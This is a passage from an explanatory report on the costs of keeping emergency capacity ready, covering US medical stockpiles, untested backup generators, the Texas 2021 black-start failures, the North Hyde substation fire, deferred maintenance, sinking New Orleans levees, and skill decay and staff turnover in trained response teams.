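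In April 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, reported that the state had spent $452.8 million on medical equipment for which it had no clear maintenance plan. If annual upkeep cost the same share of the purchase price as it does for the federal ventilators, it would come to about $16 million a year. The true figure depends on what the state bought, but keeping the equipment working will require money for maintenance as well as storage.

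### Rotation, suppliers and spare factories

Rotating goods into everyday use before they expire can be cheaper than extending their shelf life. A hospital takes the oldest boxes from a reserve and replaces them with new ones. It would have bought those supplies anyway, so the extra costs are mainly storage and handling. But rotation works only if hospitals use the product quickly enough, so it is little help with smallpox treatments, which they rarely need. If goods last *L* years, hospitals must use at least 1/*L* of the stock every year. The national stockpile held 626 million N95s in February 2022, so with a five-year shelf life, hospitals would have had to take about 125 million a year. In practice they would need to take more, because they need time to use the supplies before they expire.

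The law has also limited rotation. A 2021 federal strategy called for the stockpile to move goods into the commercial market or humanitarian programmes before they expired. But officials told GAO in 2022 that the stockpile had no legal authority to sell its goods. They had asked for permission to sell them and spend the proceeds on replacements. The government can give supplies away, as it did when it began distributing 400 million N95s to the public in January 2022, but it then needs new money to restock.

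Another option is to pay a supplier to hold the stock, which may include rotating it. The national stockpile ended its last such contracts in 2017. Officials said the contracts had been poor value or had done little for preparedness, for example because the distribution sites were too close together. ASPR returned to suppliers during the pandemic, committing $1.1 billion in two years, although about 60% of that was for packing and distributing vaccination kits. Officials concluded that it was worth paying a supplier to rotate one expensive drug with a short shelf life. They thought using a supplier usually cost more than government storage for protective equipment, which is cheaper and lasts longer. This makes sense because rotation saves the most money on goods that are expensive to replace and expire quickly.

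A government can also hold fewer goods and pay for the ability to make more. *Preparedness with a System Integrating Inventory, Capacity, and Capability for Future Pandemics and Other Disasters* (Li, Sodhi, Tang and Yu, 2023) proposes combining a stock of goods with reserve production capacity and the capability to expand production. The stock is still necessary because factories take time to start. During Covid-19, ASPR aimed to hold 300 million N95s, enough for 90 days at about 3.3 million a day. If reserve factories could meet that demand after 30 days, 100 million would be enough. With a five-year shelf life, the government would then have to replace 20 million a year instead of 60 million. But it would also have to pay for the factories' upkeep, which was substantial for the reserve vaccine capacity that Glennerster and colleagues modelled, and it would run short of N95s if the factories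 started late.

Storing active ingredients, the substances that make medicines work, is a middle option between storing finished drugs and keeping spare factories. The stockpile planned to buy 25 of them during the pandemic but had cancelled the purchase by March 2022. Officials said other offices were better placed to connect ingredients with the production of finished medicines. The government returned to the idea in August 2025, and the first ingredients entered a new federal reserve at the end of that year, according to ASPR's *Strengthening America’s Pharmaceutical Supply Chain* (2026). The ASPR office responsible for the reserve is also supporting domestic production of more than 30 critical medicines. The two efforts depend on each other, because patients can't use the stored ingredients until a factory turns them into doses.

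Kuiken and Gottron (2023), in *The Strategic National Stockpile*, a briefing for Congress, point out that technologies for quickly designing and producing vaccines could reduce the quantities the government needs to hold. They say the government has to keep buying for the stockpile until those technologies are proven. Fast production would be especially valuable against a new pathogen, because there would be no vaccine for it in storage. Excluding Covid-19 relief money, about three quarters of the stockpile's spending on goods from 2015 to 2021 went on products to counter two known threats, anthrax and smallpox.

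Some of that spending also kept factories open. The stockpile's 2016 review named five products to buy as a priority, to preserve the ability to make them. Four of these, for anthrax and smallpox, came from one manufacturer, which sold them mainly to the US government. Those four cost $1.7 billion from 2015 to 2021, more than a third of all purchases outside Covid-19 relief. Extending the shelf life of such products would save money on replacement but reduce the orders that support the factory. The government might then have to pay the manufacturer to stay ready, or risk being unable to replace the product when it expired.

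### What the national stockpile costs now

Congress provided $1 billion for the stockpile in fiscal year 2026, according to the operating plan from ASPR (2026), up from $980 million the year before. Stockpile officials told GAO that for many years they had spent much of their funding on maintaining existing stock, including replacing expired goods, and had little left for new products. An anthrax vaccine in the stockpile expires after four years and a smallpox pill after seven, so officials have to keep reordering both just to maintain the same supply.

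The budget also has to cover holding and managing the goods. From 2015 to 2021, HHS committed $4.8 billion to buying products for the stockpile outside Covid-19 relief, and another $1.6 billion to storage, transport, staff and other costs, or about 33 cents for every dollar committed to goods. The 2027 budget request from ASPR (2026) includes about $62 million for the stockpile's staff alone.

Officials estimated that the stockpile needed $1.8 billion in 2022, including $672 million for newly developed products. The remaining $1.1 billion or so is roughly what it would take to maintain existing stock. Congress provided $845 million. The $1 billion for 2026 is still less than $1.1 billion, even before allowing for inflation or for the equipment the stockpile acquired during the pandemic.

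More recent estimates are higher. ASPR's *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise Multiyear Budget* (2026), published in July, puts the stockpile's needs at $2.05 billion in 2027, $2.12 billion in 2028 and $2.32 billion in 2029. These figures cover both replacing existing products and adding new ones, as up to 13 products developed with federal support are due to enter the stockpile by 2029. ASPR compares them with funding of $750 million a year, the amount the President had proposed for 2026. Congress approved more than that, so the shortfall may be smaller than this suggests. But if funding stayed at $1 billion, it would cover less than half of the estimated needs each year.

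The agencies that would spend the money produced these estimates, without weighing the stockpile against other uses of public funds. But GAO, which is independent of those agencies, also found a shortage. In July 2021 the stockpile contained most of the types of product that government experts had recommended, but too little of most of them to meet the recommended quantities. GAO also found that ASPR had never estimated the full cost of reaching those quantities, so Congress could not tell how much protection it was giving up.

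### When to let stock go

States may have to stockpile more medical supplies themselves. ASPR's *Preparedness Starts with Ready Jurisdictions* (2026) says the national stockpile now gives priority to specialised products, many of which are not readily available from ordinary suppliers, while a new programme helps state and local governments build their own reserves. Local stocks can reach patients sooner, but they need upkeep. When GAO surveyed 62 state, local and territorial health departments, 57 had started or expanded a stockpile during the pandemic. Of the 60 that had one, 57 ranked funding among the three kinds of federal help they needed most, and 26 expected to shrink their stockpile or did not know what would happen to it.

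Shrinking a stockpile can be the right decision. An item is worth keeping for another year if its expected benefit in that year exceeds the cost of keeping it. If the chance of an emergency is 2% a year, spending $700 a year on a ventilator is worthwhile if the machine would provide more than $35,000 of benefit in an emergency. A ventilator that saved a life would easily meet that test. The last few thousand machines in a large reserve might not, because hospitals may never have enough patients who need them or staff to operate them.

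An owner that can't afford full upkeep may also get more protection from a smaller reserve. A state with money to service half its ventilators could keep that half ready and sell or give away the rest. If it kept them all and serviced each one half as often, it might not know which would work. Obsolescence can also justify disposal. ASPR officials questioned the value of storing Covid-19 test kits because the kits detect only one disease.

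Owners can recover more value from surplus stock before it expires. A hospital can use masks that are still in date, but expired ones may be worth nothing and still cost money to remove. One health official told GAO that there was no money to store, maintain or even dispose of the protective equipment bought during the pandemic.

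## Backup infrastructure: hidden faults and deferred maintenance

Hospital staff notice within minutes if the ordinary lighting fails, but their standby generator can have a hidden fault for months. Spare transformers, flood pumps, offline servers and switches that would cut the power to an AI data centre can too. This equipment has no expiry date, unlike a box of antibiotics, and its readiness depends largely on how often the owner tests it.

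### How long a fault stays hidden

Suppose that a standby generator develops faults at a rate of *λ* a year. Its owner tests it every *T* years and immediately repairs any fault that the test reveals. A fault is equally likely to appear at any time between two tests, so it stays hidden for *T*/2 years on average. Multiplying the number of faults a year by the time each one lasts gives the share of time that the generator is dead:

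average unavailability ≈ *λT*/2

At 0.2 faults a year, or one every five years, the approximation gives 10% for a generator tested yearly. The exact figure is 9.4%, because the approximation also includes new faults in a generator that has already failed. This error grows with the interval between tests, so the table uses the exact expression, 1 − (1 − e^(−*λT*))/(*λT*).

| Time between tests | Share of time dead | Chance of being dead just before a test |
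|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.8% | 1.7% |
| 3 months | 2.5% | 5% |
| 1 year | 9.4% | 18% |
| 3 years | 25% | 45% |
| 5 years | 37% | 63% |

These figures assume that a test finds every fault, but many tests check only part of what the equipment must do. Suppose a monthly test starts the engine without connecting it to the building, and so misses a fifth of the faults. If nobody runs a full test for ten years, the missed faults build up and the generator is out of order about 18% of the time over the decade. A full test once a year, with no monthly tests, would do better. Combining the short monthly test with a full yearly one lowers the figure to about 2.6%.

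Slow repairs can also cancel the benefit of frequent tests. If each repair takes six months, the generator is unavailable for roughly another 10% of the time, no matter how often the owner tests it.

The average also assumes that the emergency comes at a random moment. But a cold spell can cause both a power cut and a fault in the backup, and an intruder in a utility's network could wait until a backup is out of service before attacking.

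### Choosing how often to test

Each test takes staff time and fuel, so testing every day would be wasteful. If a generator is tested every *T* years and develops hidden faults at a yearly rate *λ*, the yearly cost of testing plus the expected loss from hidden faults is *C*/*T* + *hDλT*/2, where *C* is the cost of a test, *h* is the yearly hazard rate and *D* is the loss a working generator would prevent. This total is lowest when *T* = √(2*C*/(*λhD*)).

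Suppose a generator test costs $1,000, the yearly chance of a serious power cut is 2%, and losses would be $10 million if the generator didn't start. At 0.2 faults a year, the best interval between tests is about 12 weeks, which brings the total yearly cost of testing and expected losses to around $9,000. The total would be about $14,000 with monthly tests and about $21,000 with yearly tests.

Because the best interval varies with the inverse square root of the hazard rate, a large error in estimating that rate raises costs only modestly. If the true rate is four times what the owner assumed, the best interval is half as long, and keeping the old one costs 25% more than the minimum. This tolerance for error is useful for threats such as AI-assisted attacks on a power company, whose hazard rate nobody knows well.

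Testing also causes wear. If each start has a 2% chance of doing damage that later disables the generator, monthly tests would add 0.24 faults a year to the original 0.2, more than doubling the repair work. The generator would be broken for about one percentage point more of the time. Yearly tests would increase that time by about the same amount, because they would cause less damage but leave it undetected for longer.

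### Why a second generator helps less than it should

If two generators are each dead 9.4% of the time and their faults are unrelated, multiplying the two rates gives an estimate that both will be dead 0.9% of the time. The actual figure depends on the test dates, because each generator is least reliable just before its test. It is 1.2% if both are tested on the same day each year, and 0.7% if their annual tests are six months apart.

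Shared causes of failure matter more. Suppose that one fault in ten disables both generators, perhaps through a shared tank of contaminated fuel or the same flawed control software. With yearly tests, both would be dead about 1.7% of the time, roughly twice the figure obtained by multiplying each generator's chance of being dead. With monthly tests, both would be dead 0.09% of the time, about 13 times the multiplied figure. Frequent testing makes two separate faults at once very unlikely, so most of the remaining risk comes from shared ones.

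A neglected maintenance budget has a similar effect. If half of a region's hospitals maintain their generators, which are dead 2% of the time, and half neglect theirs, which are dead 17% of the time, the average is still about 9.5%. But if each hospital had two generators, both would be dead 1.5% of the time on average, and nearly all of those failures would happen at the hospitals that neglect maintenance.

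The emergency itself can make all the backup generators fail together. If a storm severe enough to cut the power has a 20% chance of also cutting the gas supply, a hospital whose generators all burn piped gas has at least a 20% chance of having no power in such a storm, no matter how many generators it owns or how often it tests them.

### Texas, February 2021

Most large power stations need electricity to start up, so they can't restart a grid that has collapsed completely. Grid operators pay a few stations, known as black-start units, to be able to start without outside power and help bring back the rest. Texas had 28 of these units in February 2021, when extreme cold disabled power stations and gas facilities across the state. The grid operator ordered rolling power cuts to avoid a collapse. More than 4.5 million people lost power, some for as long as four days, according to American City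 & County's *Federal report highlights Texas grid failures*.

The Texas grid came close to needing its black-start units in February 2021. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards, jointly ran the official inquiry. Their report, *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas*, found that the grid's frequency stayed below 59.4 hertz for more than four minutes on 15 February. Power stations may disconnect automatically after nine minutes below that level, so another four and a half minutes could have led to a complete blackout.

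The inquiry found that 82% of black-start units had an outage or a cut in output at some point during the storm, according to the news report *Texas power grid too reliant on natural gas*. De Chant (2021), in *Texas’ “failsafe” generators failed, risking weeks-long catastrophe*, cites a lower count by The Wall Street Journal, in which nine of the 13 primary units and six of the 15 secondary units had outages, or 54% of the total. The official figure is probably higher because it includes units that kept running at reduced output.

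Both counts cover the whole storm, so they don't show how many units would have failed if the grid had collapsed at a particular moment. Some outages were short. Austin's city utility said its primary unit ran throughout and its backup had only "brief outages", according to the Austin American-Statesman's *Texans pay millions for units that can restart power grid*.

Still, unrelated faults could hardly explain failures on this scale. If each unit had been inoperable 9.4% of the time, as in the generator example, two or three of the 28 would have been out at any one time. All 28 used natural gas as their main fuel, and the cold affected both the units and their gas supply. Daniel Cohan, an energy researcher, told the Austin American-Statesman that being available 99% of the time is no use if a unit fails in the most critical hours. A unit's average availability can therefore overstate its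 readiness for the event it is meant for.

The stated design limits were also a poor guide. American City & County reported that 81% of the power station outages the inquiry blamed on freezing happened when the temperature was above the minimum the station was supposed to withstand.

The inquiry led to FERC's *Blackstart and Next-Start Resource Availability in the Texas Interconnection* (2023), a closer study of the black-start units. Staff from FERC, NERC and regional bodies interviewed nine electricity and gas companies and reviewed their documents. They found that most gas production and processing plants in Texas depend on the grid for electricity, and the gas companies said that few of their sites had backup power. In a blackout, the gas plants would need electricity to supply gas, but the black-start units would need that gas to restore electricity. The grid operator had run simulations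 to confirm that it had enough black-start units, but it had assumed that gas would keep flowing.

Some gas-fired units can also burn oil stored on site, but at the time of the study the operator did not require owners to show that these units could start on oil. One owner said that its unit had to start on gas before it could switch. Another needed grid electricity to start its unit, though a neighbouring grid could supply it. FERC and NERC staff recommended testing units with both the gas and the outside power cut off, which would reveal such limits.

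Under the required tests, each unit must start by itself once a year, and energise a power line and carry a load every three years. Every five years it must start the largest motor at the next power station in the restart sequence. A fault that only the five-year test can reveal would stay hidden for two and a half years on average. Several owners test more often than required. One switches fuels monthly in winter and quarterly the rest of the year, and said it had learned things it might otherwise have missed.

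From 2024, the operator planned to require a test start on oil and enough oil on site to run at full output for 72 hours. That would reduce dependence on gas, but one owner said new oil deliveries take 7 to 20 days, so a long restart could still exhaust the supply. The black-start unit and the next station in the sequence are often close together, which makes joint tests easier but may leave both relying on one gas pipeline.

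If the operator requires more demanding tests without paying more, it may also end up with fewer black-start units, even if they are better tested. FERC and NERC staff noted that some tests would mean cutting power to households, and that some owners already decline to offer black-start service because of the extra work. The operator's number of applicants has fallen over time.

### The North Hyde fire

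The hidden-fault formula assumes that the owner repairs whatever a test finds, but the owner of the North Hyde substation in west London did not. A transformer there caught fire late on 20 March 2025, cutting power to 71,655 homes and businesses and leading Heathrow Airport to close. The *North Hyde Review Final Report* (2025), by Britain's National Energy System Operator (NESO), gives the most likely cause as moisture in one of the transformer's bushings, the insulated connectors that carry current into it.

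National Grid, which owns the transformer, had evidence of the moisture almost seven years earlier. Oil samples from July 2018 put the bushing in the company's most serious category, which under its guidance meant that a fault was imminent and the bushing needed replacing. Staff recorded the result, but nobody took the required action. A clearer sampling procedure followed in 2020, but it did not require a review of old results.

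Later maintenance might have given staff another chance to notice. The company scheduled basic maintenance for October 2021 but gave priority to riskier work elsewhere. In October 2022 a problem with the neighbouring transformer prevented the work, and in September 2024 a defect at another substation kept North Hyde in service. The company then rescheduled the work for May 2025, and later for November. Each postponement had a plausible reason, but together they left the transformer without basic maintenance from July 2018 until the fire.

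As a substitute, National Grid had technicians check every three months for heat and for radio interference, which can indicate electrical faults. These checks can detect some of the problems moisture causes, but not moisture itself, and they raised no concerns in December 2024. The next check was due three days after the fire. The transformer also scored 12.7 on a scale where 100 means the end of its working life, but the score left out bushings, including the one that was failing, because they are replaceable.

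The fire suppression system also had a known fault. A 2022 review found that it didn't work, and it was still out of service when the fire started. NESO could not establish whether a working system would have made a difference. National Grid thought one would probably have been ineffective against such a violent failure.

When the burning transformer disconnected at 23:21, the substation's spare transformer took over automatically and no customer lost power. But the fire damaged a second transformer, which stood close by with no fire barrier between them, and it disconnected 28 minutes later. The spare was about 30 metres away and undamaged, but it shared the second transformer's circuit to the grid, so it lost its supply too. National Grid had no process for judging the combined risk at a site from overdue maintenance, a broken suppression system and equipment placed close together.

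Heathrow also had more backup than it could use in time. It has three separate supply points, and two of them still had power. The airport doesn't normally link them, because a fault on the public network could then send damaging currents through its own cables. Engineers had to reroute the supply by hand, which took about the 10 to 12 hours they had expected. All the terminals had power again by 10:56 the next morning. The runway generators, by contrast, started automatically and kept the runways supplied.

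A backup's readiness depends on how soon the owner needs it. Heathrow's two working supply points were of little use because the airport had to close before it could switch to them. Heathrow had considered the loss of one supply point unlikely, and NESO found no evidence that it had rehearsed for it. Automatic switching would have shortened the interruption, but the airport would have to buy and maintain extra equipment.

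The energy regulator Ofgem opened an investigation after the report came out, according to Gulf News' *Heathrow power outage was due to equipment issue known for years*.

### Deferred maintenance as a debt

The transformer was one of many behind schedule for maintenance. In May 2025, 108 of National Grid's 805 transformers (13%) were outside their normal maintenance cycle, within the company's own limit of 15%. Such a limit tracks overdue work across the company, but it gives a site with several problems no more weight than a site with one minor delay.

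Engineers often describe overdue work as a debt. The cost of the postponed repairs is the principal, and the interest is the further damage that occurs before they are made, as when a leaking roof rots the beams below it. Suppose an owner has a $100 million backlog that becomes 5% more expensive each year, and the buildings need another $20 million of maintenance annually. If the owner pays for only 80% of the new work, the backlog reaches about $150 million after five years. Of the $50 million increase, $20 million is skipped work and about $30 million is interest.

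Postponing a repair can still be sensible. Waiting saves money if the cost of the repair rises more slowly than the discount rate and the equipment can do its job in the meantime. Repairs to a building that the owner plans to close may never be worth doing. For standby equipment, though, the owner also has to weigh the risk that an emergency comes before the repair.

The largest measured backlogs are in the US government. Federal accounting standards require agencies to report estimated deferred maintenance in their financial statements, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Deferred Maintenance and Repair at Civilian Agencies*. GAO's *Federal Real Property* (2025) reports that the repair backlog for federal buildings more than doubled between 2017 and 2024, to $370 billion. GAO warned that neglected buildings need replacing early, which can cost significantly more than repairing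 them on schedule.

The armed forces account for much of the total. GAO's *Installation Maintenance* (August 2026) reports that the Department of Defense's maintenance backlog grew from $137 billion in 2020 to an estimated $285 billion in 2025, about 11% of the estimated value of its buildings and other structures. The department uses a model to estimate how much regular maintenance these structures need, based on their type, size and location. It aims to fund 90% of that amount but funds about 80%.

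That shortfall explains only part of the increase. The department asked for nearly $20 billion in 2025 for maintenance, restoration and modernisation combined. Even if all of that had been for regular maintenance and covered 80% of the need, the gap would have been about $5 billion a year, or $25 billion over five years, whereas the backlog grew by $148 billion. For delayed repairs becoming more expensive to explain the rest, their cost would have had to rise by about 13% a year. The cost of some repairs may have risen that fast, but higher building prices, newly discovered repairs and changes in the estimates probably contributed as well.

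Officials at four other agencies similarly attributed their growing maintenance backlogs to limited funding, rising costs, and the age and number of their buildings. Their combined backlog rose by about $22 billion, or 83%, between 2017 and 2022, according to GAO's *Federal Real Property* (2023). GAO recommended that agencies tell Congress why their backlog estimates change, because otherwise nobody can tell whether buildings are decaying faster or repairs have become more expensive.

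Estimates for the same buildings can also differ widely. The General Services Administration (GSA), which manages federal offices, reported a backlog of $3.1 billion for 2022, according to FEDweek's *Deferred Maintenance Taking a Toll on Federal Buildings, Says GSA*. By June 2026, its estimate of maintenance needs was $25.8 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Federal Building Selloff Faces $26 Billion Repair Hole* (2026). In March 2026, the Public Buildings Reform Board's *Deferred Maintenance in GSAs Portfolio* (2026) put the backlog at about $50 billion. Decay alone could not raise GSA's figure eightfold in four years, so most of the difference must come from what each estimate includes. The board recommends federal properties for sale, and a high repair bill strengthens the case for selling.

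The annual spending needed to keep a backlog from growing may be more useful to a budget office than the size of the backlog. GSA put this spending at more than $1.6 billion a year in its plan for 2026, according to FEDweek's *Maintenance Backlog at Federal Buildings Accelerating, Says GSA*. That is about 6% of the agency's later estimate of the total backlog and 3% of the board's.

None of these totals measures readiness. A dollar of overdue work on a car park counts the same as a dollar on a hospital's standby generator, though only the generator work affects what happens in a blackout. GAO found that the Department of Defense had not fully determined how underfunding maintenance affects its missions, and that the department's repair records were too unreliable to show how well maintenance was working. The owner of a resilience asset would learn more from a list of the overdue repairs that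 could stop the asset from working, with the date each fell due.

### Flood defences that sink

Some assets protect less over time even when their owners keep up with ordinary repairs. After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, the US Army Corps of Engineers built a new system of levees, floodwalls, gates and pumps around the city for about $14 billion. The Corps designed it to hold back a storm surge with a 1% chance of occurring in any year. But the levees are heavy banks of earth on soft ground, so they settle under their own weight while the land beneath them subsides and the sea rises. In April 2019, less than a year after finishing the main works, the Corps warned that the system could stop meeting the 1% standard as early as 2023 unless the levees were raised.

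Losing a little height each year can greatly increase a levee's flood risk. Suppose, with invented figures, that a levee loses 15 millimetres a year relative to the sea, and that every 30 centimetres lost doubles the yearly chance of a surge flowing over it. A levee that starts at the 1% standard would face a 2% yearly chance after 20 years and 4% after 40. Over the first 30 years, the chance of at least one such flood would be 41%, compared with 26% if the levee had kept its height relative to the sea.

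The Corps dealt with this differently for levees and floodwalls. It built the concrete walls with an allowance for decades of higher water because they are difficult to raise, and planned to add earth to the levees, which are easier to raise, as they sank. The walls cost more at the start but should need less work later, as long as the ground beneath them is stable. In 2025, Tulane University researchers published satellite radar measurements showing that sections of floodwall are sinking by more than two centimetres a year, which suggests that the ground isn't stable everywhere.

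A levee that has lost height may look sound from the road, so its owner needs to survey it regularly, just as a hospital needs to test its generator. The owner also has to raise the levee on schedule. In the invented example, restoring the lost 30 centimetres every 20 years would keep the average yearly chance of flooding at about 1.4%. Starting each cycle with the levee 30 centimetres above the standard would lower the average to about 0.7%. This would require one extra layer of earth at the outset, but the amount of raising every 20 years would stay the same.

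## Trained people: forgetting, turnover and reliance on AI

Most backup equipment, unlike a levee, needs people who know how to operate it, and their readiness can decline even when the equipment is in good order. They forget what they don't practise, they leave, and they may get less practice once software does part of the work. Regular practice deals with forgetting, but people who leave have to be replaced, and recruits may never learn to do a task by hand if software was already doing it when they arrived.

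### How quickly people forget

*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combined 178 results from studies in which people learned a task, stopped practising and took a test later. It expressed the loss of skill in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's scores vary.

| Time without practice | Number of results | Average loss (standard deviations) |
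|---|---|---|
| Less than a day | 3 | about 0 |
| 1 to 7 days | 89 | 1.01 |
| 8 to 14 days | 13 | 1.52 |
| 15 to 28 days | 19 | 0.93 |
| 29 to 90 days | 33 | 0.65 |
| 91 to 180 days | 7 | 1.39 |
| 181 to 365 days | 11 | 1.03 |
| More than a year | 3 | 1.27 |

A loss of 1.27 standard deviations means that the average person did worse after a year without practice than about 90% of people had done straight after training. These figures don't show what share of their skill people lost, so they can't be converted directly into a depreciation rate. The article's abstract puts the loss after a year at 1.4, slightly more than the detailed results show, and only three results cover a gap that long.

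The losses don't rise steadily with time, probably because the studies behind each row used different tasks. About 88% of the results came from laboratories, where people may care less about remembering what they learned than a nurse or grid engineer would. Earlier reviews of skill decay relied on a modest number of studies, most of them with short gaps, according to *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a much larger review with 1,344 results.

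In the 1998 analysis, people lost more skill at mental tasks than at physical ones, with average losses of 1.15 and 0.75. The loss was about three times as large for tasks judged on accuracy as for those judged on speed. People also did much worse when the test conditions differed from those in training, although only four results covered this. These findings are discouraging for incident response teams, because working out what an intruder has done to a network is mental work that has to be accurate, and a real attack seldom resembles the training.

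The evidence is mixed on whether people forget fixed procedures, such as pre-flight checks, faster than open-ended skills, such as problem solving. Arthur and colleagues expected fixed procedures to fade faster but found the opposite, with a loss of 0.71 for fixed procedures and 1.04 for open-ended skills. Another meta-analysis, *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, found that fixed procedures did fade faster. A team that relies on a memorised checklist should therefore keep a written copy.

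### How often to refresh a skill

Cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) offers better evidence on refresher training, because hospitals need many people who can do it and practice dummies can record the depth and speed of every chest compression. *The Effect of “Online–Simulation–Bedside” Three-Step Teaching Method* cites a study of 205 medical students who had taken a CPR course. A month later they still had 90% of what they had learned. That share fell to 74% after a year and a half and 62% a year later, and it was 61% three and a half years after the course. This is equivalent to losing about 13% of what remained each year, but the students lost a tenth in the first month and almost nothing in the last year. A hospital that assumed a steady 13% annual loss would therefore overestimate its staff's ability for most of the period.

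Frequent practice seems to help people keep their skills. *Analysis of acquisition and retention of cardiopulmonary resuscitation skills* (Silva, Couto and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial by Anderson and colleagues that randomly assigned 167 people to train at different intervals. Of those who trained monthly, 58% performed excellently, compared with 26% of those who trained every three months, 21% every six months and 15% once a year.

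Silva and colleagues found no difference between medical students who practised every three months and those who practised every six. The median score was 98% in both groups. However, only 43 students completed the trial, which was designed to detect only a large difference. The training was cheap because a dummy with a feedback screen replaced the instructor. The researchers estimated that training 500 students a year would cost $26 per student in the first year and $18 after that, compared with $27 for a traditional course.

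In *Effects of deliberate practice at different training frequencies on long-term retention*, Huang, Ling and colleagues (2026) tested a single refresher on 148 newly qualified nurses in China. All of them took a CPR course, and half had a second session three months later. Six months after the course, scores on a 74-point skills test had fallen by about one point among nurses who had the refresher and about eight points among the rest. But the refresher group had also scored lower straight after the course, so they had less to lose, and the refresher had no statistically significant benefit after adjusting for this. The two groups worked at different hospital sites, which may also have affected the results. At six months, the typical nurse in each group scored below the pass mark of 60.

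Together, the trials suggest that yearly CPR training is too infrequent, that monthly practice works best, and that the difference between three and six months is small. Researchers have not yet established the best interval, according to *Training interval in cardiopulmonary resuscitation*, which reports a trial of 475 nursing students. Applying any of these intervals directly to cybersecurity or AI incidents would be risky, because the work is less physical and the correct response changes more often.

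The best interval also depends on how many people could do the job. Monthly practice takes 12 sessions a year and, going by Anderson's trial, gives one person a 58% chance of performing excellently. The same 12 sessions could train 12 people once a year, of whom 1.8 on average would perform excellently. A hospital that wants capable people on every ward may do better to train many staff rarely, although it won't know which of them are good. If only two people on a specialist team could do a job, the team has to train them often.

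### When trained people leave

Practice helps only the people who stay. If 15% of a team's trained members leave each year and nobody replaces them, 44% will remain after five years and 20% after ten (0.85¹⁰). If those who stay also lose 10% of their skill each year through lack of practice, the team will have about 7% of its original ability after ten years.

Even a team that replaces everyone who leaves will always have some posts empty or filled by trainees. Suppose a post stays empty for six months after someone leaves, and the recruit then needs a year to become fully trained. If 15% of staff left each year, about 8% of posts would be empty at any time and trainees would fill another 14%. A team with 20 posts would therefore have about 16 fully trained members. If a quarter of the staff left each year, it would have about 13.

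Knowledge that only a few people hold disappears faster than headcount falls. Suppose a 20-person team investigates AI incidents, and four members are each the only one who can do an essential task, such as recovering an AI agent's activity logs. With 15% annual turnover and no replacements, the team would have 17 members on average after a year, but the chance that all four specialists were still there would be only 52%. After two years, that chance would be 27%.

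Training a second person for each task would raise to 91% the chance that the team could still do all four tasks after a year. The team would then have to train a new second person whenever one left. The benefit would be smaller if colleagues tended to leave together, for example because a company hired several of them at once.

Headcount is therefore a poor guide to the readiness of public bodies that would respond to AI incidents. In the United States these include the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend government networks and essential services, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models. The UK's AI Security Institute also tests models. Any of them could keep its headcount steady and still lose the only person who knows how to do a particular job. A better guide would be a list of essential tasks that shows how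 many people can do each one and how long it would take to train another.

### The cost of keeping Ebola teams ready

The American hospitals that prepared for Ebola show what it costs to maintain specialist teams. During the 2014–2016 epidemic in West Africa, CDC designated 56 hospitals as Ebola treatment centres. Each needed an isolation unit and staff trained to treat patients without becoming infected. Herstein, Le and colleagues surveyed the hospitals for *Update on Ebola Treatment Center Costs and Sustainability, United States, 2019* (2020) and found that setting up a centre had cost $1.43 million on average. A few expensive building projects raised that average, and half the hospitals had spent less than $937,500.

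A later survey, *The utility and sustainability of US Ebola treatment centers* (Herstein, Biddinger and colleagues, 2022), found that keeping a centre ready cost an average of about $234,000 a year. That is 16% of the average set-up cost, whereas servicing the federal ventilators costs 3% to 4% of their purchase price. At a 3% discount rate, the present value of maintaining one centre would be about $2.0 million over ten years, $4.6 million over thirty and $7.8 million indefinitely, excluding set-up.

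Staff account for much of the difference. In the 2019 survey, hospitals reported average upkeep costs of about $103,000 for administration and $71,000 for staff training, compared with $26,000 for protective equipment. It is unclear whether those amounts covered one year or the whole period since 2014, so they are more useful for comparing types of cost than for setting a budget.

The people who ran the centres also changed. In 2019, 22 centres had a different main contact from the one in the previous survey, three and a half years earlier. That implies annual turnover of about 13% if the 22 are out of all 56 hospitals, or 23% if they are out of the 37 that replied. A rate of 15% a year is therefore plausible for such a programme.

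Federal preparedness grants ended in May 2020 for all but ten regional centres. When Herstein and colleagues surveyed the hospitals again in early 2021, four of the 37 that replied had closed their programmes. With closures found by earlier surveys, that brought the total to at least seven of the original 56. All four blamed the loss of federal funding, but three had closed before the grants ended, one as early as 2015. Those three also said Ebola had come to seem less of a threat. Only one of the four would take on the role again if funding returned, so a later grant might not bring back teams disbanded after an earlier cut.

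The number of closures may understate the effect of ending the grants, because nineteen hospitals did not reply and temporary Covid-19 money was available to hospitals that might otherwise have struggled. Of the seven operating centres whose federal funding had already lapsed or fallen, five were unsure whether they could continue without it.

The trained teams proved more adaptable than the isolation units during Covid-19. Of the 29 centres that answered questions about the pandemic, 28 said their existing staff and facilities had helped their hospital respond. At nearly all the centres, Ebola staff trained colleagues elsewhere in the hospital. But about half the centres had capabilities they never used, including isolation units with only one or two beds. The hospitals made these judgements themselves, and the survey did not compare them with hospitals that had no Ebola team.

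The network now has 13 regional centres, which must train their staff every quarter. The federal government gives them a total of $21 million a year, according to Reuters' *US domestic treatment centres ready for Ebola even as Kenya plans persist* (2026). That is about $1.6 million per centre, far more than the average upkeep cost in the 2021 survey, but regional centres also train and advise other hospitals. When Reuters contacted them during an Ebola outbreak in June 2026, nine said they could receive patients exposed to the virus, and the other four did not reply.

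In 2025 the government also provided money to add as many as 75 hospitals at the level below the regional centres. *From Ebola to H5N1* (Lo Piccolo, McGuire and colleagues, 2026) warns that this was a one-off payment and that many hospitals have struggled to maintain such capabilities without lasting support. If each new hospital cost as much to maintain as each of the earlier centres, keeping all 75 ready would cost nearly $18 million a year.

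### Practice that AI takes away

An Ebola team goes without practice because patients are rare. Staff who use AI every day may lose practice because the software does part of their work. Some of the most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. AI software can mark suspicious areas on the screen during the examination.

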